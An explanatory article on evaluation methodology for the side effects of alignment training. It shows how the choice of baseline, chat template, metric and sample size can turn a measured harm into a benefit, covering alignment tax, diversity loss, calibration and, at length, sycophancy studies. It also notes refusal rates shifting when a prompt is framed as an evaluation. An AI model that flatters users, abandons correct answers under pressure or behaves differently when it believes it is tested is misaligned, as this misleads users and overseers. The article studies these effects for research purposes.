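# How evaluation design choices reverse conclusions about the side effects of alignment training

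## What a claim about the cost of alignment training compares

Alignment training is the part of a language model's training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers have reported side effects. Compared with the models they started from, assistants may do worse on some tests of ability, agree too readily with users, give less varied answers, and show more confidence than their accuracy supports. Every such report depends on a comparison, for which researchers must choose a test, the wording of the prompt, and an earlier model to compare with the assistant. Several reported harms have appeared as benefits when other researchers chose differently. Sometimes the original measurement was faulty. In other cases both measurements were sound but measured different things, and it takes care to tell these cases apart.

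### From base model to assistant

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text, so it continues whatever document it is given. If a user types a question, the model may answer it, but it may also write more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this initial training.

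Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. The examples normally come in a chat template, a fixed markup that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so the tuned model learns to process prompts in that format. A base model has usually been trained on little or no text in that format.

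Preference tuning then uses judgments about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model is trained to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

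Many recent models are trained further with reinforcement learning in which a program computes the reward, for example by running a unit test on the model's code or checking its final answer against the known one. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) sums up the training stages as SFT teaching form, preference tuning teaching taste, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaching judgment.

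Developers don't all follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one open model, Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a version of another, Olmo 3, that went from the base model straight to reinforcement learning. Base training can also overlap with post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into a late phase of base training, so even the Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on some of what post-training teaches. "The effect of alignment training" can therefore mean the effect of quite different things, depending on which versions of a model a researcher compares.

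### The four side effects

An alignment tax is capability lost through alignment training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described the worry that aligned models would be weaker than raw ones, but also allowed for the opposite result, an alignment bonus. Later papers extend the term. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for a loss of variety in responses, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses it to cover losses in reasoning, calibration and diversity. The narrow sense of lost capability is more useful for determining whether the effect is positive or negative, because the properties grouped under the broader sense can change in opposite directions.

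Sycophancy is agreeing with or yielding to the user when the evidence does not warrant it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define it more loosely, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In a common test, the evaluator suggests a wrong answer after the model has answered a question correctly, then checks whether the model switches. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that change to the suggested wrong one. As *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) points out, a model may also switch because it was unsure to begin with, so a flip depends both on how much the suggestion pushes the model and on the model's firmness (how far it preferred its own answer before any pressure).

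An evaluator can detect diversity loss by sending the same prompt many times and checking whether the tuned model's responses resemble one another more than the base model's do. With ten responses per question, *The Alignment Tax* found an average of 9.26 distinct groups of answers for a base model and 3.58 for its tuned version. Whether this drop is harmful depends on which answers disappeared, because ten responses can be varied simply because seven of them are wrong in different ways. Effective diversity tries to account for this by counting only outputs above a quality threshold.

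A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70 percent confidence and gets 70 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even where accuracy improves.

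### The claim as a difference

All four claims have the same form. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the alignment tax as the score of the model before alignment minus its score afterwards, for a given metric and test suite. Turning the subtraction round, so that a higher score after tuning comes out positive, and spelling out what a score depends on, gives

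$$\Delta(d) = S(T, d) - S(B, d), \qquad d = (\text{metric, prompt format, items, decoding}).$$

T is the tuned model, and B is the baseline model or condition the researcher compares it with. The metric is the rule that turns outputs into a number. The prompt format is everything around the question, such as a chat template or a few worked examples. The items are the test questions, and decoding is how the evaluator draws text from the model, including how much randomness to allow. For accuracy, a negative Δ is a tax and a positive Δ is a bonus. The signs are reversed for flip rates and calibration error, because higher values are worse.

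Suppose, to begin with, that both scores reflect a single underlying ability A, plus an error e that the design introduces:

$$S(M, d) = A(M) + e(M, d)$$

$$\Delta(d) = [A(T) - A(B)] + [e(T, d) - e(B, d)]$$

A measurement error that is the same for both models cancels out when their scores are compared. A strict grader or an awkward prompt doesn't affect the comparison if it lowers both scores by the same number of points. If it lowers one score more, the measured difference is wrong, and it has the wrong sign when the difference in errors is larger than the difference in ability and in the opposite direction. Small true effects are the easiest to reverse this way, and many reported side effects are a few points.

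Giving both models the same prompt is worth doing because it holds d constant. But the two errors may still differ, since the prompt may be natural for only one of the models.

In a hypothetical example, two researchers test the same base and tuned models on the same 100 multiple-choice questions. One uses plain text with a few worked examples in the prompt, while the other uses the chat template and no examples.

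| Prompt format | Base model | Tuned model | Difference (tuned − base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, worked examples | 62% | 58% | −4 points |
| Chat template, no examples | 41% | 66% | +25 points |

One of them reports an alignment tax of 4 points and the other a bonus of 25, and both calculated correctly. Moving from plain text to the chat template lowers the base model's accuracy by 21 points and raises the tuned model's by 8, so the difference between them changes by 29 points, from −4 to +25. Had both models lost 21 points, the difference would have stayed at −4. From the same four accuracies, a colleague who used each model's better format would compare 62 for the base model with 66 for the tuned model and report a bonus of 4.

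The base model's raw output under the chat template helps show which headline is right. Suppose 30 of its 100 responses contain no answer because the model went on to write an imaginary user's next message, and the grader marked all 30 wrong. Of the other 70, it got 41 right, or 59 percent. Most of the 21-point drop would then come from responses that gave the grader no answer to read. Leaving those responses out doesn't fully correct the score, since the 30 questions may have been harder than average. Counting them as wrong is fair if the claim is about how useful each model is as a chat assistant, but not if it is about what the models know.

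### What counts as a reversal

A sign reversal is a change of evaluation design that turns a measured harm into a measured benefit, or the reverse. Design changes that alter only the size of an effect are far more common and don't count as reversals. For example, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that tuning raised calibration error by an average of 13.1 points without the chat template and 15.8 with it. The tuned version was worse in all six of their models, with or without the template. Similarly, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training raised one model's refusals by 33.6 points when the prompt was framed as a safety evaluation, 18.6 when it was framed as real deployment, and 21.8 when it was framed as neither.

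Where the sign does change, there are four possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

An artifact is a measurement that fails for one of the models. The 30 unreadable responses are an artifact if the question was what the base model knows. A measurement can also fail for the tuned model. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that scoring only the first line of output suits a base model but is unfair to a chat model that opens with a preamble, although in that study the comparison came out the same under either rule. Evaluators can establish an artifact by reading the outputs, repairing the measurement and running it again. If the reversal disappears, one of the two results was wrong and should be discarded.

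A change of construct is harder to accept because neither metric is faulty. Two metrics that share a name measure different things, and post-training moves those things in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that, on story-writing prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between a base model and its reasoning-tuned version, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Whether diversity rose or fell therefore depends on which kind is meant. The equation with a single ability A does not apply here, since each metric has its own A. Correcting the metrics would not make them agree, so the claim has to be reworded to specify the kind of diversity.

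Sometimes the effect of alignment training really does differ by model size or task (an interaction), even though the metric stays fixed and works properly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that RLHF lowered small models' average accuracy on prompts without worked examples but raised that of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Someone who tested only small models would be right to report a loss of accuracy in those models, but wrong to extend that finding to large ones.

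An average over benchmarks can hide differences in how tuning affects each task. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures capability as the plain mean over a set of benchmarks, a common choice. If tuning adds 6 points on one benchmark and takes 4 off another, the mean change is +1. If a third benchmark resembles the second and also shows a loss of 4, including it makes the mean change −0.7. The sign therefore depends on which benchmarks are included, even though the models are the same.

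Then there is noise, which is dull and probably deserves to be the first suspect. In the invented example the −4 amounts to four questions out of 100. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.58 \times 0.42}{100}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 points, so the supposed tax is indistinguishable from no effect at all. The +25 is more than three standard errors from zero and would survive. With 2,000 questions the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and a difference of −4 would mean something. (Both models answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question usually narrows the margin further.) Verma mentions an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500. More items or repeated runs will expose a reversal of this kind, and until someone has done that there isn't much point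 in looking for a deeper cause.

A real case may fit more than one label. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three model families from base model to final release. They found that sycophancy fell on a test of whether models abandon correct answers, but rose on tests of whether they agree with opinions and give flattering advice. The tests clearly measure different behaviors, which points to a change of construct. But the base models also produced more malformed responses than the later versions, so part of the reversal could be an artifact. Determining how much would require re-examining the base models' outputs.

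## Which model counts as "before": the choice of baseline

At least four baselines can serve as B in the difference S(T, d) − S(B, d). Most researchers use the raw base model, so the difference covers all of post-training. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, measured the InstructGPT regressions against GPT-3. If B is the SFT checkpoint (the version saved when instruction tuning ended), the difference covers only preference tuning and whatever followed it. A base model with a good prompt is a stricter baseline, because the difference then excludes anything a prompt could already bring out. Users mostly compare a model with its previous release, but that difference can also include the effects of a new base model and new data, so it is weak evidence about alignment training.

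Differences between successive stages add up to the total:

$$S(T) - S(B) = [S(T) - S(\text{SFT})] + [S(\text{SFT}) - S(B)]$$

The two terms can have opposite signs, so a harm in the total may not come from the stage named in a paper's title. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, is an example. Between base training and SFT, its developers added a phase called mid-training, which used a smaller and better selection of data. Yang and colleagues found that the model abandoned correct answers at a rate of 65.9 percent after base training, 24.5 percent after mid-training and 53.4 percent after SFT. The SFT version is therefore 12.5 points less sycophantic than the base model but 28.9 points more sycophantic than the mid-trained checkpoint that SFT started from. Only the comparison with the mid-trained checkpoint isolates the effect of SFT, because the comparison with the base model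 also includes the 41.4-point fall during mid-training.

### Whether base models agree with users

A dispute that began in 2022 was about how sycophantic models are before any tuning. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave models a short biography in which a user stated an opinion, then asked which of two answers the model favored. In one item, a natural language processing researcher says that work on text generation is going well and asks whether the model agrees that most of it is on the wrong track. Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size but hardly depended on the number of RLHF steps, and it was already high at zero steps. On that evidence, RLHF adds almost nothing to this kind of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn it from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

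The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the NLP questions on OpenAI's models soon afterwards and got a very different picture. Chance is 50 percent.

| Model | Training | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie | base | 48% |
| davinci | base, larger | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | base, later generation | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | SFT on highly rated responses | 60% |
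| text-davinci-002 | SFT on highly rated responses | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 93% |

In a more careful rerun in 2023, davinci scored 53.7 percent and a newer base model, davinci-002, scored 53.5 percent. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4 scored 56.7 percent on 1,000 questions. So OpenAI's base models were close to neutral, and only some of the tuned ones agreed heavily.

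Readers of the 2023 rerun looked for a difference in method. Perez pointed out that nostalgebraist seemed to have averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, whereas his team had counted the questions on which that answer was more probable. This could have mattered a great deal, because a model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55 percent on every question scores 55 percent by averaging and 100 percent by counting. But when nostalgebraist applied the counting rule, the results barely changed. Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompt ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words raised davinci's score to 56.7 percent and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6 percent.

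Another commenter suspected that the "zero steps" model was not a raw base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model fine-tuned to behave as though it had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, a technique called context distillation. If the "zero steps" model had been trained this way, its sycophancy might have come from the assistant in those conversations. This was a good hypothesis, but Perez had already said that the paper used no context distillation, before RLHF or anywhere else.

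The remaining difference is the base models themselves, which came from different companies and were trained on different text. Later results also vary between model families. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) note in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that a separate team found agreement with the user in Google's PaLM base models from 62 billion parameters up, and that instruction tuning raised it further. When Yang and colleagues reran the Perez questions on their three model families, the base models agreed with the user about 72 percent of the time and the final releases 92 to 94 percent. Those base models agreed much more often than OpenAI's old ones, but Yang and colleagues also scored the answers differently, using a language model to judge the written answers and dropping unclear ones.

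Base models don't seem to share a single level of sycophancy. RLHF adds roughly none in Anthropic's models, while the step from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 adds 36 points in OpenAI's. Both results could be right for the models they describe.

The zero-steps score also depends on the prompt given to the base model. Perez's prompt labeled the two speakers "Human" and "Assistant", so the model was predicting what a character called Assistant would say. Perez had a reasonable argument for the bare labels, which was that they leave the assistant's personality open and so average over the assistants a model might imagine. Even so, the score measures the base model under only one prompt.

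### Mode collapse and text-davinci-002

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which agreed with users 95 percent of the time, had already led to a larger misattribution. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022 with "due to RLHF" at the end of its title, described how the model kept returning to a few outputs. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same evasive answer every time, often with more than 99 percent probability on each successive token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the sampling temperature, which adds randomness, didn't restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4 (1 is the unmodified setting), and at 1.9 the text became nonsense.

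OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The author added a correction at the top of the post and published it separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explaining that dozens of people had discussed the model's oddities "due to RLHF" for months without anyone objecting. According to OpenAI's published description, which was easy to misread, the available models used the same human feedback data as InstructGPT and a "similar but slightly different" method. OpenAI later documented the method, FeedME, as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

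The correction removes the evidence against RLHF but doesn't rule it out as a cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have become narrow by imitating them, though nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also from Conjecture, examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It reported that this model did not fixate on 97, and that across four prompts the base model did not consistently have higher entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability) than the tuned ones. But the post at first used davinci as its base model, and a commenter objected that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both descended from code-davinci-002.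 With davinci as the baseline, the author had found a prompt on which the base model had by far the lowest entropy, which would have made it look as if tuning reduced mode collapse. With code-davinci-002, no prompt showed such a stark difference, and the author revised the post.

Another reader thought the measurement missed the phenomenon, since a model can be uncertain about each next word and still end every story the same way. That is a reasonable objection to the metric, but the baseline had a simpler problem. The model text-davinci-002 had a different base model from davinci and had also been fine-tuned on other models' outputs, and for a while people called the whole difference RLHF.

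### Base models that have already practiced

Even the correct ancestor can be a poor "before" if its developer put post-training material into base training, as the developers of OLMo 3 did. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied a mild and legitimate form of this, in which a model is trained on the kind of task a benchmark contains but not on the benchmark's questions. Besides adding instruction data, some developers rewrite documents as questions and answers, and others choose their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

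The study covered 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests. When they gave practice data to only some of the older models, they produced an artificial gap of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Training all the models on the practice data closed that gap too. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers could both create the effect and remove it.

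This matters for the alignment tax because older models gained far more from the extra training than newer ones did. Suppose that instruction tuning adds 7 points to a model's score through practice at multiple choice and takes away 3 by damaging its knowledge. An old base model will show a bonus of 4 points. A new one that has already had the practice will show a tax of 3, although the damage is the same. Fine-tuning both models on the same task data before testing them would remove this confound for a claim about knowledge. This approach is less suitable for sycophancy or calibration, since more fine-tuning could change the behavior under study.

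Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, is the most discussed case of base models that may already have been trained on chat-like data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question, as a chat model would, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base was the most likely to carry on writing as if the question were the start of a document. On five mathematics benchmarks, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent with no template, 23.8 percent with four worked examples, and 0.0 percent with a template that another developer had designed for reasoning. Against these baselines, a tuned version that averaged 30 percent would show a loss of about 8 points, a gain of about 6, or a gain of 30. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the base model on questions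 joined to their answers, and call it "already SFT-like". *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the models' instruction-following to the large amount of synthetic data in their base training.

The same family breaks the pattern in a study of sycophancy and related biases. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, counted how often a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, turned a model from the right option to the wrong one. The Llama-3.1 base model did so 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo showed the same lopsidedness, with the base model at under 4 percent of the tuned model's count. For Qwen2.5 the base model switched 5,580 times and the tuned one only about 3,680, so tuning looks like a cause of the problem in four families and a partial remedy in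 the fifth. Alibaba's own report says that earlier tuned Qwen models filtered the base training data and wrote some of it, which may be the reason, though as Gupta and colleagues say, comparing the two checkpoints can't test it. (These are counts of switches. A base model that gets fewer questions right without the cue has fewer answers to lose, so the ratios probably exaggerate the contrast somewhat.)

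Leaked test questions are a worse problem than practice on similar tasks. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, it reproduced the rest for more than half of the problems. Given only the first 40 percent, it still completed 39.2 percent of the problems. The base model's score on that benchmark is therefore partly recall. If post-training disrupts that recall, the score can fall without any loss of mathematical ability.

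### Separating the stages

Many studies have only two checkpoints, the base model and the release. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at forecasting simulated epidemics that grow fast and then collapse. At the longest horizon, post-training multiplied the forecast error at least tenfold on 41 percent of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63 percent for the 405-billion-parameter model. They write that the contrast "bundles RLHF with broader post-training", and attribute the damage to post-training as a whole. Two checkpoints can't separate the effects of individual training stages, so a calibration study that compares only a base model with an RLHF release can't show whether SFT had already caused the harm.

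Open pipelines supply the missing checkpoints. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the developers published the model after SFT, after DPO and at release, so researchers can calculate three differences for each, but only one for Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Tülu 3 also starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, which Meta tuned with its own recipe. The two tuned families therefore share a "before", and differences between them can't come from base training. Yao and colleagues ran the same test on 13 checkpoints from these five families and traced two forms of sycophancy to different stages. Deferring to a claim in the prompt came from base training, and giving way when the user objects came from post-training.

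Studies can disagree about the effect of a training step even when every checkpoint is available. For the newer OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised sycophancy by only 2 to 4 points on each of their three benchmarks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement more than doubled at the same step on its own measure. Since the checkpoints are the same, the difference must come from the tests.

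Open data also allowed that paper to go beyond comparing checkpoints and rerun the DPO stage with different preference data. The official Tülu 3 used pairs of responses that a GPT model had judged. Replacing these with pairs built by delta learning, where one model supplies the preferred response and another the rejected one, made the resulting model significantly more sycophantic. In 15 further runs with different pairs of source models, the trained model's sycophancy closely followed the ratio of the preferred-response model's sycophancy to the rejected-response model's. The measured effect of DPO therefore depends partly on which preference data the developer chose.

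Some bundling remains even here, because commercial models that had already been tuned on preferences wrote much of the SFT data in open recipes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify this influence. As with text-davinci-002, the step from base model to SFT checkpoint may include the effects of another developer's RLHF.

### Base models with a good prompt

Some of the ability that tuning appears to add was already in the base model, but a bare question didn't bring it out. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens with rules for a good assistant and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. With that prompt, the base model Mistral-7B scored 4.63 on the paper's own test set, against 4.44 for Mistral's official tuned version. Against this baseline, instruction tuning made the model slightly worse. The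 paper also gives a case where the tuned model wrongly denied that Facebook had changed its name, and suggests that tuning had made it forget.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on more models, and the advantage mostly disappeared. They used MT-Bench, an established benchmark on which GPT-4 grades a model's answer to a question and then its answer to a follow-up.

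| Model | First answer: prompted base / tuned | Follow-up: prompted base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

For Mistral, whether the tuned model scores higher depends on whether one looks at the first answer or the follow-up. The stronger models score higher on both after tuning, and the difference is much larger on the follow-up. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was because the prompt contained no example of a follow-up. When they added some, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The tuned version scored 7.73, so nearly half of the apparent benefit of training came from the lack of follow-up examples in the prompt.

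Some of the improvement credited to URIAL's prompt came from the decoding settings. URIAL's developers had always picked the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, against 7.00 with the full prompt. The base model's score was sensitive to the settings, while the tuned model's hardly changed. An evaluator who samples from both models at a high temperature will therefore measure a larger benefit from tuning than one who doesn't.

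A prompted baseline separates the gain a prompt can produce from the gain training adds. On first answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples, 7.81 with URIAL's three examples plus three more that Zhao and colleagues had selected, and 8.27 after official tuning. The prompt therefore recovered 1.56 of the 2.02 points gained, and training accounts for the other 0.46. The same comparison would be useful for side effects. If a base model becomes as sycophantic as the tuned one after reading a few examples of a polite assistant, then much of the sycophancy comes from the assistant role, and tuning has mainly made that role permanent.

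How much the prompt recovers depends on how much effort goes into finding a good one. With the three original examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached only 6.95, which would leave 1.32 points to attribute to training. The better prompt reached 7.81, but part of that score is probably fit to the test, because Zhao and colleagues chose the extra examples by searching for ones that raised the MT-Bench score.

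## Prompt format: plain text, chat template and worked examples

Zhao and colleagues searched for prompts that suited a base model. Many evaluators instead give the base and tuned models the same text, often in the tuned model's chat template, and the base model may then not answer the test questions at all.

### Why a base model can fail a test in chat format

When an evaluator puts a multiple-choice question in a chat template, the prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This marker came before every response in the fine-tuning data, so the tuned model predicts an answer there. The base model has not had this fine-tuning, so it may continue with a greeting, a second question or a line of code instead of an answer letter.

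Evaluators often take the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. This always produces a letter, even if the model gave nearly all of its probability to other tokens. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues compared the letters A to P in this way. That range includes "A" and "I", so a base model that was about to start a sentence with either word could be recorded as choosing an option.

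When a base model fails to answer questions, tuning looks beneficial on a test of accuracy but harmful on a test of sycophancy. The accuracy test counts each failure as a wrong answer. The sycophancy test leaves those questions out of its count, because a model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave, so the base model seems to resist pressure.

Plain text avoids the chat template's markers. The evaluator writes out the question and ends with a label such as "Answer:", which the base model can continue as it would a page from an exam. Worked examples can make the expected form even clearer, since the model only has to continue the pattern. But they don't always help, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics.

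### Misleading cues in two formats

In the July study, the Llama-3.1 base model switched to a suggested wrong answer 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. Gupta and colleagues used seven kinds of cue, including a user's guess, an irrelevant fact, and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They concluded that susceptibility to these cues comes largely from alignment tuning, because four of the five model families showed a gap of this kind.

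They also looked for traces of the cues in the models' activations, using a simple classifier to distinguish the questions on which the tuned model switched its answer from those on which it didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cue improved the classifier's score by only 0.01 to 0.09 in those four base models. In the tuned models, the classifier scored 0.20 to 0.31 above a random classifier. This seemed to confirm the behavioral result, but the activations came from the same prompts, so any problem with the format affects both.

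The July paper doesn't name its template, but it says that each base model and its tuned version received byte-identical prompts, built with the tuned model's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). In October, three of the same researchers listed the July study among comparisons made in chat format, and argued that such comparisons can mislead (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026, *Many Biases, One Circuit*).

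Part of the problem is that the July study reported counts rather than rates. Suppose a tuned model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a cue makes it abandon 240 of those answers. Its base model, which performs poorly with the template, gets only 100 right and abandons 40. The tuned model looks worse because it abandons six times as many correct answers, but it abandons a smaller share of them, 30 percent compared with the base model's 40 percent.

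The July data also include the number of correct answers each model kept, so we can calculate the rate at which each abandoned correct answers. The difference between base and tuned models is smaller when measured by these rates than by the number of switches, but it is still large. The Llama base model abandoned 11 of 3,173 correct answers, or 0.3 percent, and the tuned version abandoned 5,953 of 12,686, or 47 percent. Mistral's base model made only 1.7 percent as many switches as its tuned version, but it abandoned 6.6 percent of its correct answers, compared with 50 percent for the tuned version.

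More seriously, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model processed the question. A model that answers "A" to everything will be right on about a quarter of four-option questions, and its flip rate will be zero because no cue changes its answer. There are signs of this in the July data. On the smallest test, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each gave exactly 81 correct answers and changed none of them. Four separately trained models are unlikely to get the same score by processing the questions, so they were probably repeating one letter. On the test with misleading arguments, the OLMo base model gave no correct answers, so there were none for the arguments to change.

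In October, Gupta and colleagues tested six pairs of models in plain text and in chat format. They scored each pair only on questions that both models answered correctly without a cue. In chat format, four of the base models answered only 11 to 16 percent of questions correctly, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. That left 31 to 51 usable questions for each of these pairs, compared with 93 to 207 in plain text.

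| Model | Chat template: base / tuned | Plain text: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% / 62% | 70% / 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% / 37% | 71% / 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% / 48% | 75% / 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% / 77% | 33% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% / 14% | 51% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20% / 15% | 25% / 8% |

In chat format, tuning seems to raise the flip rate in the first four models. In plain text, the rate instead falls clearly in Gemma-2-9B and Llama, and falls in Gemma-2-2B by too little to distinguish from zero. It still rises in OLMo, but by 10 points rather than 58. The researchers repeated the plain-text test using the models' written answers, because for base models these matched the letter probabilities on only 60 to 93 percent of prompts. Every change kept its direction, but OLMo's rise was no longer statistically significant.

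These results also make sense of the July exception, Qwen2.5, whose base model switched more often than its tuned version. In October it did so in both formats. The Qwen base model could evidently handle the chat template, perhaps because its developer had included chat-like text in base training. Qwen probably stood out in July because it was the only base model that could take the test properly. (The October comparison didn't include Mistral, so Mistral's July result remains unchecked.)

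Gupta and colleagues also tested directly whether learning the format is enough to make a model follow misleading cues. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, then tested it in chat format on 400 prompts whose cues had misled Meta's tuned Llama. Before fine-tuning, the model chose the suggested wrong option on a little over 20 percent of such prompts. Afterward, it did so on 86 to 94 percent, compared with 80 percent for the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 programming examples raised the rate to between 81 and 91 percent. A few programming exercises seem unlikely to have taught deference to users. More likely, they taught the model to answer questions in this format, and the tendency to follow cues came with it.

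Putting example conversations in the prompt had part of the same effect without any training. On a separate set of 383 prompts, the Llama base model in chat format answered 11 correctly without the cue and abandoned none of those answers when the cue was added. With eight unrelated dialogue exchanges in the prompt, it answered 97 correctly and abandoned 46 percent. With the same exchanges written as plain questions and answers, without chat roles, it answered 53 correctly and again abandoned none. So the examples alone weren't enough to make the model abandon correct answers, and the chat roles mattered too. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the template doesn't create sycophancy by itself.

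The July evidence that tuning creates the weakness is mostly an artifact, because the measurement failed for the base models. Post-training still affects how strongly models follow cues. Meta's tuned Llama and the final Tülu 3 model share a base model, but the average cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model. Gupta and colleagues also compared DPO checkpoints with the reinforcement-learning checkpoints trained from them. The effect of cues grew after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 tests, usually by 1 to 8 percentage points. Both checkpoints had learned the template, so this comparison avoids the measurement problem in the July result.

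### How much diversity the template removes

The template can also change a tuned model's behavior even when the measurement is sound. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions in the full chat template and as bare text. The nine tasks included answering questions, finishing stories and recommending books. For most tasks, they sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. For the open-ended ones, they sampled 1,024 responses and measured how evenly these covered different topics or titles.

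Diversity was lower with the chat template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story-completion test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When asked for random news, one model wrote mostly about science with the template, but covered sports, health and politics when given the bare instruction. Removing the template's special markers while keeping the words "user" and "assistant" restored only some of the diversity.

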